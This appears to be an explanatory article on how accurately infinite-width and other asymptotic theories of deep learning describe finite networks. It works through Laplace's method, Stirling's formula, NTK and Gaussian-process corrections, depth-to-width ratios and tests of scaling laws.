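# Do asymptotic theories of deep learning hold for networks of realistic size?

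## What is a leading-order approximation, and when does it count as accurate?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and deep learning is the practice of setting those numbers using examples. Exact results about such functions are rare, so theorists often study a limit in which some quantity, such as the number of neurons or the amount of data, grows without bound and the equations become simple enough to solve. An asymptotic theory is a description that becomes exact in such a limit. Real networks are finite, so the theory's usefulness depends on how much of their behavior the limit leaves out.

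### Networks and posteriors

In the simplest kind of network, an input passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The width m is the number of entries (neurons) in each layer, and the depth k is the number of layers. The network has roughly d = k × m² weights, which are its parameters. For example, a network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has about ten million parameters.

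Training uses n samples, or n tokens (fragments of words) for a language model. A loss L measures how badly the network's outputs fit those samples. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers L fastest. The training compute C is the total arithmetic this takes.

Gradient descent ends with a single setting of the parameters. Bayesian statistics keeps a whole probability distribution over settings. It starts from a prior π₀(w), which records how plausible each setting w was before any data arrived, and reweights it by how well each setting explains the data. The result is the posterior, which Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions*, writes in a form equivalent to

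π(w) ∝ e^(−nL(w)) π₀(w).

Here L(w) is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the n samples. Because n is in the exponent, parameter settings with even slightly worse loss have almost no weight once n is large, and the posterior concentrates around the best settings. Turning the right-hand side into probabilities requires dividing it by its integral over all d parameters, which nobody can compute exactly for a real network.

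### Stirling's formula, step by step

Laplace's method approximates integrals of this shape, and the factorial n! = 1 × 2 × … × n is a good place to watch it work, since the right answer is known. The factorial is also an integral:

n! = ∫ xⁿ e^(−x) dx, from 0 to infinity.

Substituting x = nt puts n in the exponent, where it plays the part that the sample count plays in a posterior:

n! = n^(n+1) ∫ e^(−n(t − ln t)) dt.

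The function t − ln t has its minimum at t = 1, where its value is 1 and its second derivative is also 1. When n is large the integrand has a sharp peak there, and, as Olver explains in *Asymptotic Methods*, the neighbourhood of the peak supplies almost the whole integral. So replace t − ln t by the parabola 1 + (t − 1)²/2, and let the integral run over all t, including the negative values where the original had nothing. What remains is a bell curve of width 1/√n, whose area is e^(−n) √(2π/n). Multiplying by n^(n+1) gives Stirling's formula:

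n! ≈ √(2πn) (n/e)ⁿ.

This is the leading-order term, the part that dominates as n grows. The method can also recover what the parabola left out. Temme (2013), in *Asymptotiek*, gives the next terms:

n! = √(2πn) (n/e)ⁿ × (1 + 1/(12n) + 1/(288n²) + O(1/n³)).

The terms after the 1 are corrections, and 1/n is the expansion parameter, the small quantity whose powers set their size. In the first correction, 1/(12n), the cubic part of t − ln t contributes 5/(6n) and the quartic part contributes −3/(4n). These nearly cancel, so Stirling's formula is unusually accurate partly by luck. Another integral with the same n but less cancellation could have a first correction ten times as large.

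At n = 1 the leading term is 7.8% low, and at n = 10 it is 0.8% low. Multiplying by 1 + 1/(12n) cuts the error at n = 1 to 0.1%, but adding the second correction increases it again, as the first row of the table shows. Temme notes that the infinite series does not converge. For any fixed n, adding more terms eventually increases the error.

| n | Integrals multiplied (d) | Leading term only | With 1/(12n) | With 1/(288n²) too |
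|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.8% low | 0.1% low | 0.2% high |
| 10 | 1 | 0.8% low | 0.003% low | 0.0003% high |
| 10 | 1,000 | low by a factor of about 4,000 | 3% low | 0.3% high |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | low by a factor of about e^8,331 | low by a factor of about 6 × 10¹³ | high by a factor of about 14 |

The lower rows are the relevant ones for networks, because a posterior over d parameters is an integral in d dimensions. The simplest such integral is a product of d copies of the one above. With 1,000 copies at n = 10, the approximation to each factor is still only 0.8% low, but the shortfalls multiply, making the product too small by a factor of about e^8.3, or roughly 4,000. With a million copies, one for each parameter of a small network, even the first correction, which was nearly exact in one dimension, leaves the answer wrong by a factor of tens of trillions.

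The error in the product therefore depends on d/n, not just on the number of samples. The product's dimensions do not interact, and the error can grow faster with d when they do. *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2024) analyzes an integral with a quartic exponent in which the dimensions interact, and shows that the first correction is of order d²/n, the second of order (d²/n)², and so on. Once d² exceeds n, later corrections in that example are no longer smaller than earlier ones.

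### A limit is not an error bar

A theorem that a formula becomes exact as n goes to infinity does not by itself bound the formula's error at n = 10,000. For example, relative errors of 1/(12n) and 1,000,000/n both vanish in the limit, but at n = 10,000 the first is less than 0.001%, while the second means the error is 100 times the true value.

As Temme defines it, O(1/n³) means that the error stays below some constant times 1/n³ once n is large enough. The notation specifies neither the constant nor how large n must be. *Effective Laguerre asymptotics*, a study of how one family of polynomials behaves at large order, points out that such an error term is useless for rigorous numerical work until someone finds the constant.

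Mathematicians have bounded the error of Stirling's formula explicitly. For every n from 1 upwards, the true factorial lies between Stirling's value and that value times e^(1/(12n)). This bound has no unspecified constants, and at n = 10 it guarantees an error below 0.84%. Results this strong are much scarcer in high dimensions. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, observe that physicists have long used Laplace expansions for systems with many degrees of freedom, and that they typically justify them by pointing to a large parameter and checking afterwards that the discarded terms look small. Such a check is useful, but it covers only the terms that someone has computed.

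### When two quantities grow at once

Networks have several sizes, and a theory may send more than one of them to infinity. The result can depend on the order in which they grow, or on their ratio if they grow together. For a product of d factorials, each equal to n!, Stirling's approximation gives about e^(−d/(12n)) times the true value. If n grows while d stays fixed, this ratio tends to 1 and the relative error vanishes. If d grows while n stays fixed, the ratio tends to 0 and the approximation is worthless. If both grow with d = 12n, the ratio stays near e^(−1), about 37%, however large they become. A real model has one finite value of each size, so someone has to decide which limit it resembles.

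The best-studied case for networks involves width and depth, which can be taken to infinity in either order, or together at a fixed ratio. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reviews earlier work on plain networks which found that the depth-to-width ratio k/m acts as a kind of effective depth. A theory that takes width to infinity first sets this ratio to zero. For a network 100 layers deep and 1,000 neurons wide, the ratio is 0.1. Whether that is close enough to zero depends on the constant that multiplies the ratio.

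The order in which width and depth are taken to infinity sometimes doesn't matter. In a residual network, each layer adds an update to the numbers it received instead of replacing them. Hayou and Yang (2023) proved in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* that if each update is multiplied by 1/√k, where k is the number of layers, both orders give the same limit for a network with random, untrained weights. Results derived by taking width to infinity first can then inform the study of networks whose depth is comparable to their width.

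Training complicates this, because gradient descent makes each layer's weights depend on every other layer's. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) extends the result to a fixed number of training steps, for networks without the nonlinear function and with a cap on the size of each update (gradient clipping). The root-mean-square gap between the network's output and its limit is then at most a constant times (1/√m + 1/√k). The constant does not depend on width or depth, but it may depend on the number of steps, and the theorem does not give its value. Before training, the gap has an exact formula, which gives about 0.05 for a very deep network of width 1,000 with inputs whose entries have an average square of 1.

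Without the cap, the average squared output after a single step goes to infinity as depth grows at any fixed width. Yet the probability that the output differs from its limit by more than any given margin still goes to zero as width and depth both grow. Both can be true because very rare random initializations produce outputs large enough to dominate the average, while the typical network stays close to the limit. Whether the limit holds therefore depends on whether accuracy is judged by the typical network or by the mean square.

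### Accurate for which quantity?

The same thing happens with the factorials. The logarithm of the product of 1,000 integrals at n = 10 is about 15,104. Stirling's formula gets this logarithm wrong by 8.3, an error of under 0.06%, but it gets the product wrong by a factor of about 4,000. A paper that plots log-probabilities could show close agreement here, but the same formula could badly mislead anyone who used it to compare the probabilities of two models, unless the errors for the two happened to cancel.

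Even in one dimension, the same approximation can be accurate for one quantity and poor for another. If the posterior for a single parameter x is proportional to xⁿ e^(−x) with n = 10, its Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred at the peak, x = 10, with a variance of 10 set by the curvature there. This approximation underestimates the total area under the curve by only 0.8%, but it gives a mean of 10 when the true mean is 11. The small error in the area is also no guide to accuracy for rare events, since the Gaussian puts the chance that x exceeds 25 at about one in a million, while the true chance is about six in ten thousand, more than 500 times higher.

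Katsevich quantifies this dependence on the question in the 2023 paper. For any quantity averaged over the posterior, the error of the Laplace approximation is the sum of a leading part, computed from third derivatives at the peak, and a remainder. Up to factors that depend on the model, the leading part is at most of order d/√n and the remainder at most of order d²/n, so accuracy in general requires d² to be much smaller than n. The leading part can be large for one quantity and zero for another. For the mean of the curve above, it equals 1, and adding it to the Gaussian's 10 gives the correct mean of 11.

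### Three ways to fail

An asymptotic formula can disagree with a real network for three reasons, which require very different fixes.

The neglected terms may be large, as in the product of 1,000 factorials at n = 10. In such cases, the solution is to include another correction or use more data per dimension.

The theory may instead use the wrong limit. If d grows in proportion to n, a formula derived for fixed d stays wrong however large n gets, and the theorist has to derive a new one with d/n held constant. Similarly, if a network learns by changing its internal representations, an infinite-width theory in which they never change has a leading term that describes a different kind of system.

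The last possibility is a formula of the right form with badly estimated constants. Abraham de Moivre found the factorial formula before Stirling did, but had only a numerical value for the constant in front, which Stirling then identified as √(2π). Suppose we had to estimate that constant from small cases. Fitting A√n (n/e)ⁿ to n = 1 alone gives A = 2.72 instead of 2.51, because A also compensates for the correction that the formula leaves out at n = 1. The fitted formula is then about 8% too high for all large n. If we also fit the exponent in the √n factor, using n = 1 and n = 2, we get 0.44 instead of 0.5. The resulting curve matches both data points exactly but is 27% too low at n = 1,000.

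Scaling laws are especially open to this last failure. A typical one has the form L = E + A/C^b, where E is the irreducible loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and researchers estimate E, A and b from small training runs. The formula is fitted to data rather than derived as the first term of an expansion, so it has no second term, and its "corrections" are just the differences between the true curve and the formula. Outside the range of the data, their size and even their sign are unknown, and a close fit inside that range does not reveal them, as with the two factorials.

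## How do researchers test an asymptotic formula on a finite network?

An asymptotic formula can fail on a finite network because the terms it neglects are large, because it uses the wrong limit, or because its constants are badly estimated. These problems call for different tests, and a formula can easily pass one test and fail another. Researchers commonly use seven tests. Some need only algebra and a little code, while others require training many networks.

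### Comparison with an exact answer

The cleanest check uses a system simple enough to solve completely, often a deep linear network, which has a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which theorists have solved the entire training process of such networks. The researcher evaluates the asymptotic formula and the exact answer at the same finite size and takes the difference. The comparison involves no fitting or sampling, so any difference is error in the formula. Close agreement rules out algebraic mistakes and missing constants.

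Solvable systems are unusual, though, and whatever makes them solvable may also remove the finite-width corrections. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) prove that some corrections vanish for the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix that records, for each pair of inputs, how similarly the network's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. In untrained networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the average NTK entry for an input paired with itself equals its infinite-width value at every width. A test that used only such entries would find exact agreement even at width 3, and would miss the corrections that appear when the two inputs differ.

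### The slope of the error

If the error is a/m, where m is the width and a is a constant, plotting the error against width on log-log axes gives a straight line with slope −1. So researchers measure the error at several widths, fit a line on these axes and compare its slope with the predicted exponent. A match supports the choice of expansion parameter over the widths tested, but it can be badly misleading about larger widths.

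Suppose the true error is 1/m + 0.01 and the researcher tests widths 4 to 32.

| Width m | True error | Line fitted to widths 4–32 | True error × m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.260 | 0.254 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 0.135 | 0.138 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 1.16 |
| 32 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 1.32 |
| 128 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 2.28 |
| 1,024 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 11.24 |

The fitted line has a slope of −0.89 and accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the four logarithms. With 10% noise in each measurement, the slope's standard error would be about 0.06. That would put −0.89 within two standard errors of −1, so the researcher would probably report a 1/m decay. But the error never falls below 0.01, and at width 1,024 it is nearly six times the value on the fitted line.

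The two terms are equal at m = 100. The local slope is −0.96 at width 4, −0.5 at width 100 and −0.09 at width 1,024, so testing widths from 32 to 1,024, for example, exposes the floor, while testing widths from 4 to 32 does not. Ruling out a floor ten times lower would require widths well past 1,000. The error multiplied by m, shown in the last column, is a better check than the slope because it would be constant if the decay were truly 1/m. Trends in the residuals, the gaps between data and fit, can also reveal a changing slope or floor, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out. Here the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, but only by about 2%, which 10% noise would hide.

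As width grows, the measured error may level off at a floor that comes from either the theory or the experiment. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, compared the outputs of 5,000 untrained networks at each width with the infinite-width prediction. Sampling a finite number of networks adds noise that doesn't shrink with width. Their fitted slopes of log error against log width ranged from −0.58 to −0.92, where −1 is the rate known for plain networks. They expected noise to flatten the slope toward −1/2, but the constant noise term in their error bound would flatten it toward zero.

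### Computing the next term

Researchers who can derive the first correction to an asymptotic formula can compare it with the leading term before running any experiment. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) does this for infinite-width networks, using ratios of finite-width terms to the infinite-width term. A ratio of 0.3 at the width of interest would be a reason not to use the leading term alone.

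Researchers can then check the correction itself by subtracting the leading term from the measurement, multiplying by m, and seeing whether the result approaches the predicted coefficient. For Stirling's formula, the relative error times n should approach 1/12, or about 0.0833, and it is 0.0844 at n = 1 and 0.0837 at n = 10. This test is much more demanding than a slope test because it checks the coefficient as well as the exponent. Guillen and colleagues made a similar comparison for the NTK, averaging over 100,000 random networks.

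This doesn't account for the terms that nobody has computed, which may shrink more slowly than the known ones. In Stirling's series for n! at n = 1, for example, the second correction is 1/24 the size of the first, which looks like rapid convergence, but the third is 77% as large as the second.

### Predicting a held-out scale

Researchers cannot derive a next term for a scaling law, so they test it mainly by prediction. They fit the formula to small training runs, then compare its forecast with a run at a larger size or training budget than any used in the fit. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this in the strictest order for particle-physics models, training the large models only after fitting the law. Backtesting requires no new large runs, because it compares the forecast with existing ones left out of the fit. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*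 (2025) repeated such a test with different caps on the fitting data to find how far ahead the forecasts stayed reliable. In backtesting, however, researchers who have already seen the results of the large runs may choose a formula that fits them.

Passing this test supports the formula and its constants together, but only as far beyond the fitted range as the test went. In the example above, the fitted line is 15% too low at width 64, which would pass under a loose tolerance, and the error grows beyond that width. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed a case in *Ambiguous Fits* where two curves fit the small runs almost equally well but imply compute requirements that differ by a factor of 75 at 300 times the fitted range.

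The percentage error also depends on which quantity it is measured against. If a model's loss is 2.00 and 1.80 of that is irreducible, a 1% error in the total loss is a 10% error in the part that more compute could remove.

### Rescaling curves from different sizes

A collapse test uses the whole curve of loss against time from a training run, while the tests so far would use only its last point. For each model size, the researcher subtracts the irreducible loss, divides what remains by its final value, and expresses time as a fraction of the full run, then plots the curves together to see whether they coincide. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that curves from different sizes could coincide more closely than curves from repeated runs of one model.

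A short calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the loss above the floor is A/d^ν + B/n^μ, for d parameters and n tokens. With compute proportional to n × d, the best split of any budget makes the data term r = ν/μ times the size term. After a fraction x of the tokens, the data term is larger than its final value by a factor of x^(−μ), so the rescaled curve is

(r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1).

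Neither d nor n appears in it. A collapse is therefore evidence that the two terms stay in balance as models grow. The test is also sensitive, because Qiu and colleagues broke the collapse by changing how the learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) scaled with width, even at small sizes where the final losses barely differed.

However, the rescaling forces every curve through the same endpoint, and the result depends on an irreducible loss that is itself fitted. Dividing by the final value also discards the level of the loss, which a forecast would need. The shape of the shared curve may also remain unexplained. *Universal scaling law* (2026) notes that earlier collapse studies described it only empirically.

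### Changing one training choice at a time

When a network's behavior differs from the theory's prediction, researchers try to find out which assumption caused the difference. They start from a setup where the two match, then change one choice, such as the learning rate or the architecture, while holding the rest fixed. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) extensively studies the factors that affect the performance of finite networks and their infinite-width counterparts.

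Giving only a network's width isn't enough to describe a test, because another setting sometimes matters more. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a network with 200 hidden neurons in which only a multiplier on the output changes. With a multiplier of 30 the weights barely move during training, and with 0.1 they reorganize around the features of the task.

Changing one thing at a time can't detect interactions. Two changes could each be harmless alone but together ruin the agreement between the formula and the network. With ten yes-or-no choices, researchers test 11 of the 1,024 possible setups this way.

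### Averaging over random seeds

Networks trained from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, give different outputs. A finite network can therefore differ from the infinite-width prediction because the average output across seeds has shifted, or because its own output differs from that average. For squared error, the expected error of one network is the error of the average output plus the variance across seeds. Both contributions are typically of order 1/m, so researchers can't tell them apart from a slope of −1 in the loss.

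To separate the shift caused by finite width from the random scatter between networks, researchers train several networks at each width and average their outputs. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) used eight per width for an image classifier. Averaging eight independent networks leaves an eighth of the variance, so the estimate of the shift is still somewhat noisy.

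Detecting a small shift takes more seeds as networks get wider. If the shift at width m is a/m and the standard deviation across seeds is b/√m, the average over S seeds has a standard error of b/√(mS). For the shift to be at least twice this, S must be at least 4m(b/a)². With a = b and a width of 1,000, that means 4,000 networks, which is feasible for untrained networks but rarely for trained ones. Passing the test also shows only that the average is right, and a few rare initializations can dominate an average, as in the residual-network example without gradient clipping.

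### When a rival theory predicts the same curve

A measurement that agrees with a theory supports it over its rivals only to the extent that they gave that result a lower probability. If two theories each gave a 90% chance of a slope near −1, observing that slope leaves their relative odds unchanged.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) argues that the loss of a network of width m should differ from its infinite-width limit by a term proportional to 1/m when the variance of the predictions around the limit shrinks as 1/m. A slope of −1 on a log-log plot of this difference against width is therefore evidence that some limit exists, but weak evidence about which one. The slope also doesn't show whether extra width helps. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) confirmed the predicted slope in trained image networks and found it consistent with finite networks doing either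 better or worse than infinite ones.

Researchers can learn more from a failed prediction than from a successful one. An expansion around infinite width predicts a universal exponent of 1, but *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) measured exponents late in training that differed from 1 and varied by task. This is evidence against using the expansion late in training, even though the networks still seemed to approach a limit.

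*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) contrasts the mainstream explanation of scaling laws, in which power laws in the data produce the power law in the loss, with newer accounts in which generic features of training produce it. Another good power-law fit would support both. A more useful experiment would change the statistics of the data and measure whether the exponent changes, as it should under the mainstream explanation but not under the newer accounts. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a partial version of this experiment, in which networks trained to predict random walks gave power-law fits nearly as good as those for natural language. A good fit on text is therefore poor evidence for any explanation that requires something peculiar to language.

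### Matching a value or only correlating with it

Some studies report that a theoretical quantity correlates with a measured one across networks. Correlation is a much weaker result than a match in value, because it ignores scale and offset. If a theory predicts errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the measured errors are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is too small by a factor of at least five.

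Predictions and measurements that both shrink with width can also correlate highly even if the theory has the wrong exponent. For example, 1/m and 1/√m have a correlation of 0.99 over widths m = 4, 8, 16 and 32, but they differ by a factor of 100 at width 10,000.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It plots predicted against observed loss for held-out runs and checks whether the points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal, and not just close to some straight line. Even then, a match is weak evidence if researchers adjusted the formula's constants to produce it, so the strongest tests have no free parameters. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) attempt such a test in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, where they predict scaling exponents from measured properties of text.

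Correlation can still be enough for some purposes, such as choosing the better of two designs, which requires only the right ranking. But a researcher needs an accurate value to decide whether an error is below a safety threshold.

### What counts as realistic scale?

Exact answers exist mostly for toy models, so researchers usually have to test a formula on a large network against measurements. They can measure the loss directly, but not the integral over all parameters that normalizes a posterior. They can check a formula for that integral against an exact answer in a toy model, but in a large network they can usually check it only against another approximation.

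Whether a test network is realistic depends more on the ratio that controls the theory's corrections than on the network's size. A network of width 100 and depth 10 has the same depth-to-width ratio, k/m, as one of width 1,000 and depth 100, so it may be a fair test of a theory whose corrections depend on k/m. But the smaller network has a thousandth as many parameters, so if both train on the same data, its ratio of parameters to training examples, d/n, is also a thousandth as large.

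Some theorems assume far more parameters than practical networks have. *An Empirical Verification of Wide Networks Theory* (Balboni and Bacciu, 2022) gives the example of VGG19, an image classifier with 144 million parameters trained on n = 1.3 million images. A theorem that requires the number of parameters per layer to grow as n² would need more than a trillion in each layer. Balboni and Bacciu therefore measured the theory's internal quantities in networks whose parameter count grows only in proportion to n.

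The accuracy of an asymptotic formula depends on training as well as network size. Before training, the weights are independent random numbers from a distribution the researcher chose, which is close to an ideal setting for a limit theorem. Because gradient descent destroys that independence, passing a test at initialization is little evidence that a theory holds after training, although failing one still counts against it.

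The two main infinite-width theories differ essentially in how small the final layer's weights are at initialization, as Simon and colleagues explain. The internal representations stay fixed during training in one theory and change in the other. Before training, however, the earlier layers can look identical in both, so testing those layers at initialization cannot distinguish the theories. A theory that correctly describes the first training steps may still not describe the last ones, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, finite-size effects accumulate and networks of different widths gradually diverge.

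## Do untrained networks of ordinary width match the infinite-width prediction?

An infinite-width theory should be most accurate before training, while the weights are still independent random numbers. Antognini (2019) says in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes* that most practitioners choose widths of 128 to 1,024. At those widths, the output of a shallow network is very close to the infinite-width prediction. The output of a deep network can be much further from it, and the output of a network that reuses its weights can be even further.

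### Why the output becomes Gaussian

Take a network with one hidden layer whose input is a single number x. Neuron i multiplies x by a random weight uᵢ and applies the nonlinear function f. The output is a weighted sum over the m neurons:

y = v₁ f(u₁x) + v₂ f(u₂x) + … + v_m f(u_m x).

The m terms are independent draws from one distribution, scaled so that the variance of y stays fixed as m grows. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of y across random initializations approaches a Gaussian.

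Antognini derives both this limit and its first correction by merging neurons in pairs. Add the terms two at a time, then divide by √2 to restore the original variance. A Gaussian distribution comes through this step unchanged. Any lopsidedness (a third-order deviation from the Gaussian) shrinks by a factor of √2, and any excess weight in the tails (a fourth-order deviation) halves. Merging m neurons into one takes log₂ m steps, so the lopsidedness ends up 1/√m times its original size and the tail excess 1/m times. Initial weights are usually as likely to be negative as positive, which means there is no lopsidedness to begin with. The leading correction is therefore the fourth-order one:

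p(y) ≈ Gaussian × [1 + (κ/24m)(z⁴ − 6z² + 3)].

Here z is y divided by its standard deviation, and z⁴ − 6z² + 3 is the fourth Hermite polynomial. The constant κ is the excess kurtosis of a single term in the sum, which is the average fourth power of that term when scaled to variance 1, minus the Gaussian value of 3.

The limit also covers several inputs at once. A network's outputs for different inputs are correlated because they depend on the same neurons, and at infinite width they are jointly Gaussian. A random function whose outputs are jointly Gaussian for every finite set of inputs is called a Gaussian process. This one has mean zero, so its covariances describe it completely. With one hidden layer, the covariances are the same at every width, and only the shape of the distribution changes.

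To test the correction, Antognini generated 100 million networks, each with 128 ReLU neurons and uniformly distributed weights, and recorded their outputs at x = 1. The deviation from a Gaussian had the predicted shape but was tiny. For these weights κ is 3.48, so the probability that y falls below any given value differs from the Gaussian probability by at most 0.0006. Sampling noise with 100 million networks is at most about 0.00005. With 10,000 networks it could be 0.005, which is large enough to hide the correction.

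Antognini then sampled 10 million networks at each of several widths from 8 to 148. The correction shrank as m^(−1.07), compared with the predicted m^(−1). The extra steepness came from the smallest widths, where the next term should matter most.

The Gaussian is less accurate in the tails. In the same width-128 network, an output more than four standard deviations from zero is about 25% more likely than the Gaussian predicts. The size of the correction also depends on details that have no effect in the infinite-width limit, such as the shape of the weight distribution. If the weights came from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance, κ would be 15, and the correction would be more than four times as large at every width.

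### How errors build up with depth

In a deeper network, all the neurons in a layer receive the same signal from the previous layer. If that signal happens to be large, it is large for all of them, so averaging over neurons can't remove this shared fluctuation.

A ReLU network is simple enough for an exact calculation. Let q be the squared length of the signal leaving one layer, meaning the sum of the squares of its m entries. The standard initialization gives each weight a variance of 2/m, where the 2 compensates for the half of the neurons that output zero. With Gaussian weights, and for a given q, each neuron in the next layer receives an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance 2q/m. ReLU passes this number on half the time and otherwise outputs zero. For each neuron:

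- The squared output averages ½ × 2q/m = q/m.
- The fourth power of the output averages ½ × 3 × (2q/m)² = 6q²/m².
- The variance of the squared output is therefore 6q²/m² − q²/m² = 5q²/m².

Adding up m independent neurons gives a new squared length with mean q and variance 5q²/m. Its second moment is q²(1 + 5/m). Every layer has fresh weights, so every layer multiplies the second moment by the same factor, while the mean never changes. After k layers, the variance of the squared length, relative to its squared mean, is

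(1 + 5/m)^k − 1 ≈ e^(5k/m) − 1.

At infinite width this is zero. At finite width, the output is a Gaussian whose variance is random. This mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. If the final layer's weights are also Gaussian, the output's excess kurtosis is exactly three times the relative variance above.

| Width m | Depth k | k/m | First correction only (5k/m) | Actual relative variance | Median squared length (average = 1) |
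|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 130 | 0.08 |

The two middle rows are nearly identical, even though one network is ten times as wide and ten times as deep as the other. The expansion parameter is k/m, the ratio of depth to width, so width alone is a poor guide to how closely a network matches the infinite-width prediction. Even in the first row, the relative variance of 5% corresponds to a standard deviation of 23%, so two random initializations of a ten-layer network of width 1,000 can easily differ by a quarter or more in the squared length of their signals. At width 128 and the same depth, the relative variance is 47%.

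In the last row, the first correction gives 5, but the correct value is 130. Adding the second correction doesn't help much, because at k = m the terms of the series are roughly 5, 12.5, 21, 26, 26 and 22 before they start to shrink quickly. The average squared length exactly matches the infinite-width prediction, but it describes individual networks poorly, because about seven in eight fall below it and a few have enormous signals.

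Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a much more general version of this result. When width and depth grow together, the logarithm of the squared length is approximately Gaussian, with variance 5k/m and mean −5k/(2m) for ReLU networks, which gives the medians in the table. The weights don't have to be Gaussian. Their fourth moment adds one term of order 1/m that doesn't build up with depth, so the 5 is the same for all the usual initializations. The theorem also applies to gradients. Very deep plain networks are so hard to train because their gradients vanish in some initializations and explode in others.

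Hanin and Nica also point out that the result for these networks depends on whether width or depth goes to infinity first. If width does, the signal's squared length keeps its initial value at every depth. If depth does, with width fixed, the signal shrinks toward zero in almost every network. Hayou and Yang showed that the order doesn't matter in residual networks that multiply each update by 1/√k, where k is the depth.

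The NTK behaves similarly. In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), Hanin and Nica showed that for a single input to a network of depth k and width m, the second moment of the NTK divided by its squared mean grows as e^(5k/m), up to constant factors. The kernel is therefore nearly the same across random initializations only if the network is much wider than it is deep. They suggested that existing expansions in 1/m could become expansions in k/m.

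*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, carries out such an expansion, in which k/m sets the relative size of the terms. The book distinguishes three regimes. As k/m goes to zero, the infinite-width theory is accurate, but the network is not deep in any useful sense. When k/m is small but not zero, the first correction is enough. When k/m is large, networks differ so much from one initialization to the next that no simple description works. The book argues that most practical networks are in the middle regime, and that residual connections allow larger values of k/m.

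How small k/m must be depends on the 5, though. At k/m = 0.1, the infinite-width prediction for the relative variance has already failed, while the corrected prediction still gives a reasonable rough estimate.

### Tests of the corrected theory

The calculation above is for a single input. The NTK and the covariances between inputs take much more algebra to calculate, because each layer's correction depends on several corrections in the previous layer. Guillen and colleagues organized this algebra with diagrams that physicists use to track interactions between particles. They used the same diagrams to calculate the quantities that control how the kernel begins to change during training.

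They compared the predictions with Monte Carlo estimates, which are averages over many randomly generated networks. The main test used four-layer networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and pairs of different inputs. At each width, they used a million networks to estimate the output covariance and 100,000 to estimate the NTK. With the first correction included, the theory agreed closely with simulation for these averages at widths above about 20, well below what practitioners would call wide.

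In a separate experiment on depth, Guillen and colleagues generated 1,000 ReLU networks of width 200, with up to 30 layers, and tried three values of the initial weight variance. The average NTK grew in proportion to depth at the standard variance, as predicted. It grew exponentially with depth at a larger variance and decayed exponentially at a smaller one.

This supports the standard initialization. But it is an easy test of the infinite-width theory, because the average NTK of a ReLU network has no finite-width correction for a single input. Individual networks of this size vary widely. By the formula above, the squared signal length at layer 30 has a standard deviation of about 105% of its mean. Averaging over 1,000 networks cuts that to about 3%, which hides the variation that anyone training a single network would face.

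The calculation is also limited to fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer receives input from every neuron in the layer before, and it mostly stops at order 1/m. A good match at four layers doesn't imply that the first correction is enough at 100 layers.

Agazzi and colleagues cover far more architectures but obtain less precise results. They prove that the distance between a finite network's distribution and its Gaussian limit is at most a constant times the sum of 1/√(width) over the hidden layers. The theorem applies to fully connected, residual and recurrent networks, and an extension covers attention, the operation with which transformers combine information from different tokens. The extension assumes that each attention score is divided by the width, so the scores stop being random in the limit. Ordinary transformers divide by the square root of the width, which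 leaves the scores random, and the proof would need a different argument to cover them.

In simulations by Agazzi and colleagues, the steepest fitted slope (−0.92) came from a four-layer network and the shallowest (−0.58) from a recurrent network run for five steps. They expected sampling noise to dominate above a width of about 70, which is below the range practitioners use, so it would be a mistake to rank the architectures by these slopes. They did not simulate attention.

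The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers or steps, and it doesn't specify its constant or how fast that constant grows with depth. The infinite-width prediction could therefore still fail completely in deep enough networks, and in recurrent networks it fails after surprisingly few steps.

### When a network reuses its weights

A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every step of a sequence. At infinite width, the predicted signal size after t steps is the same as after t layers of a feedforward network, in which every layer has its own weights. At finite width the two networks behave very differently, because a random matrix stretches some directions slightly more than others. A recurrent network stretches the same directions again at every step, while each new matrix in a feedforward network favors different ones.

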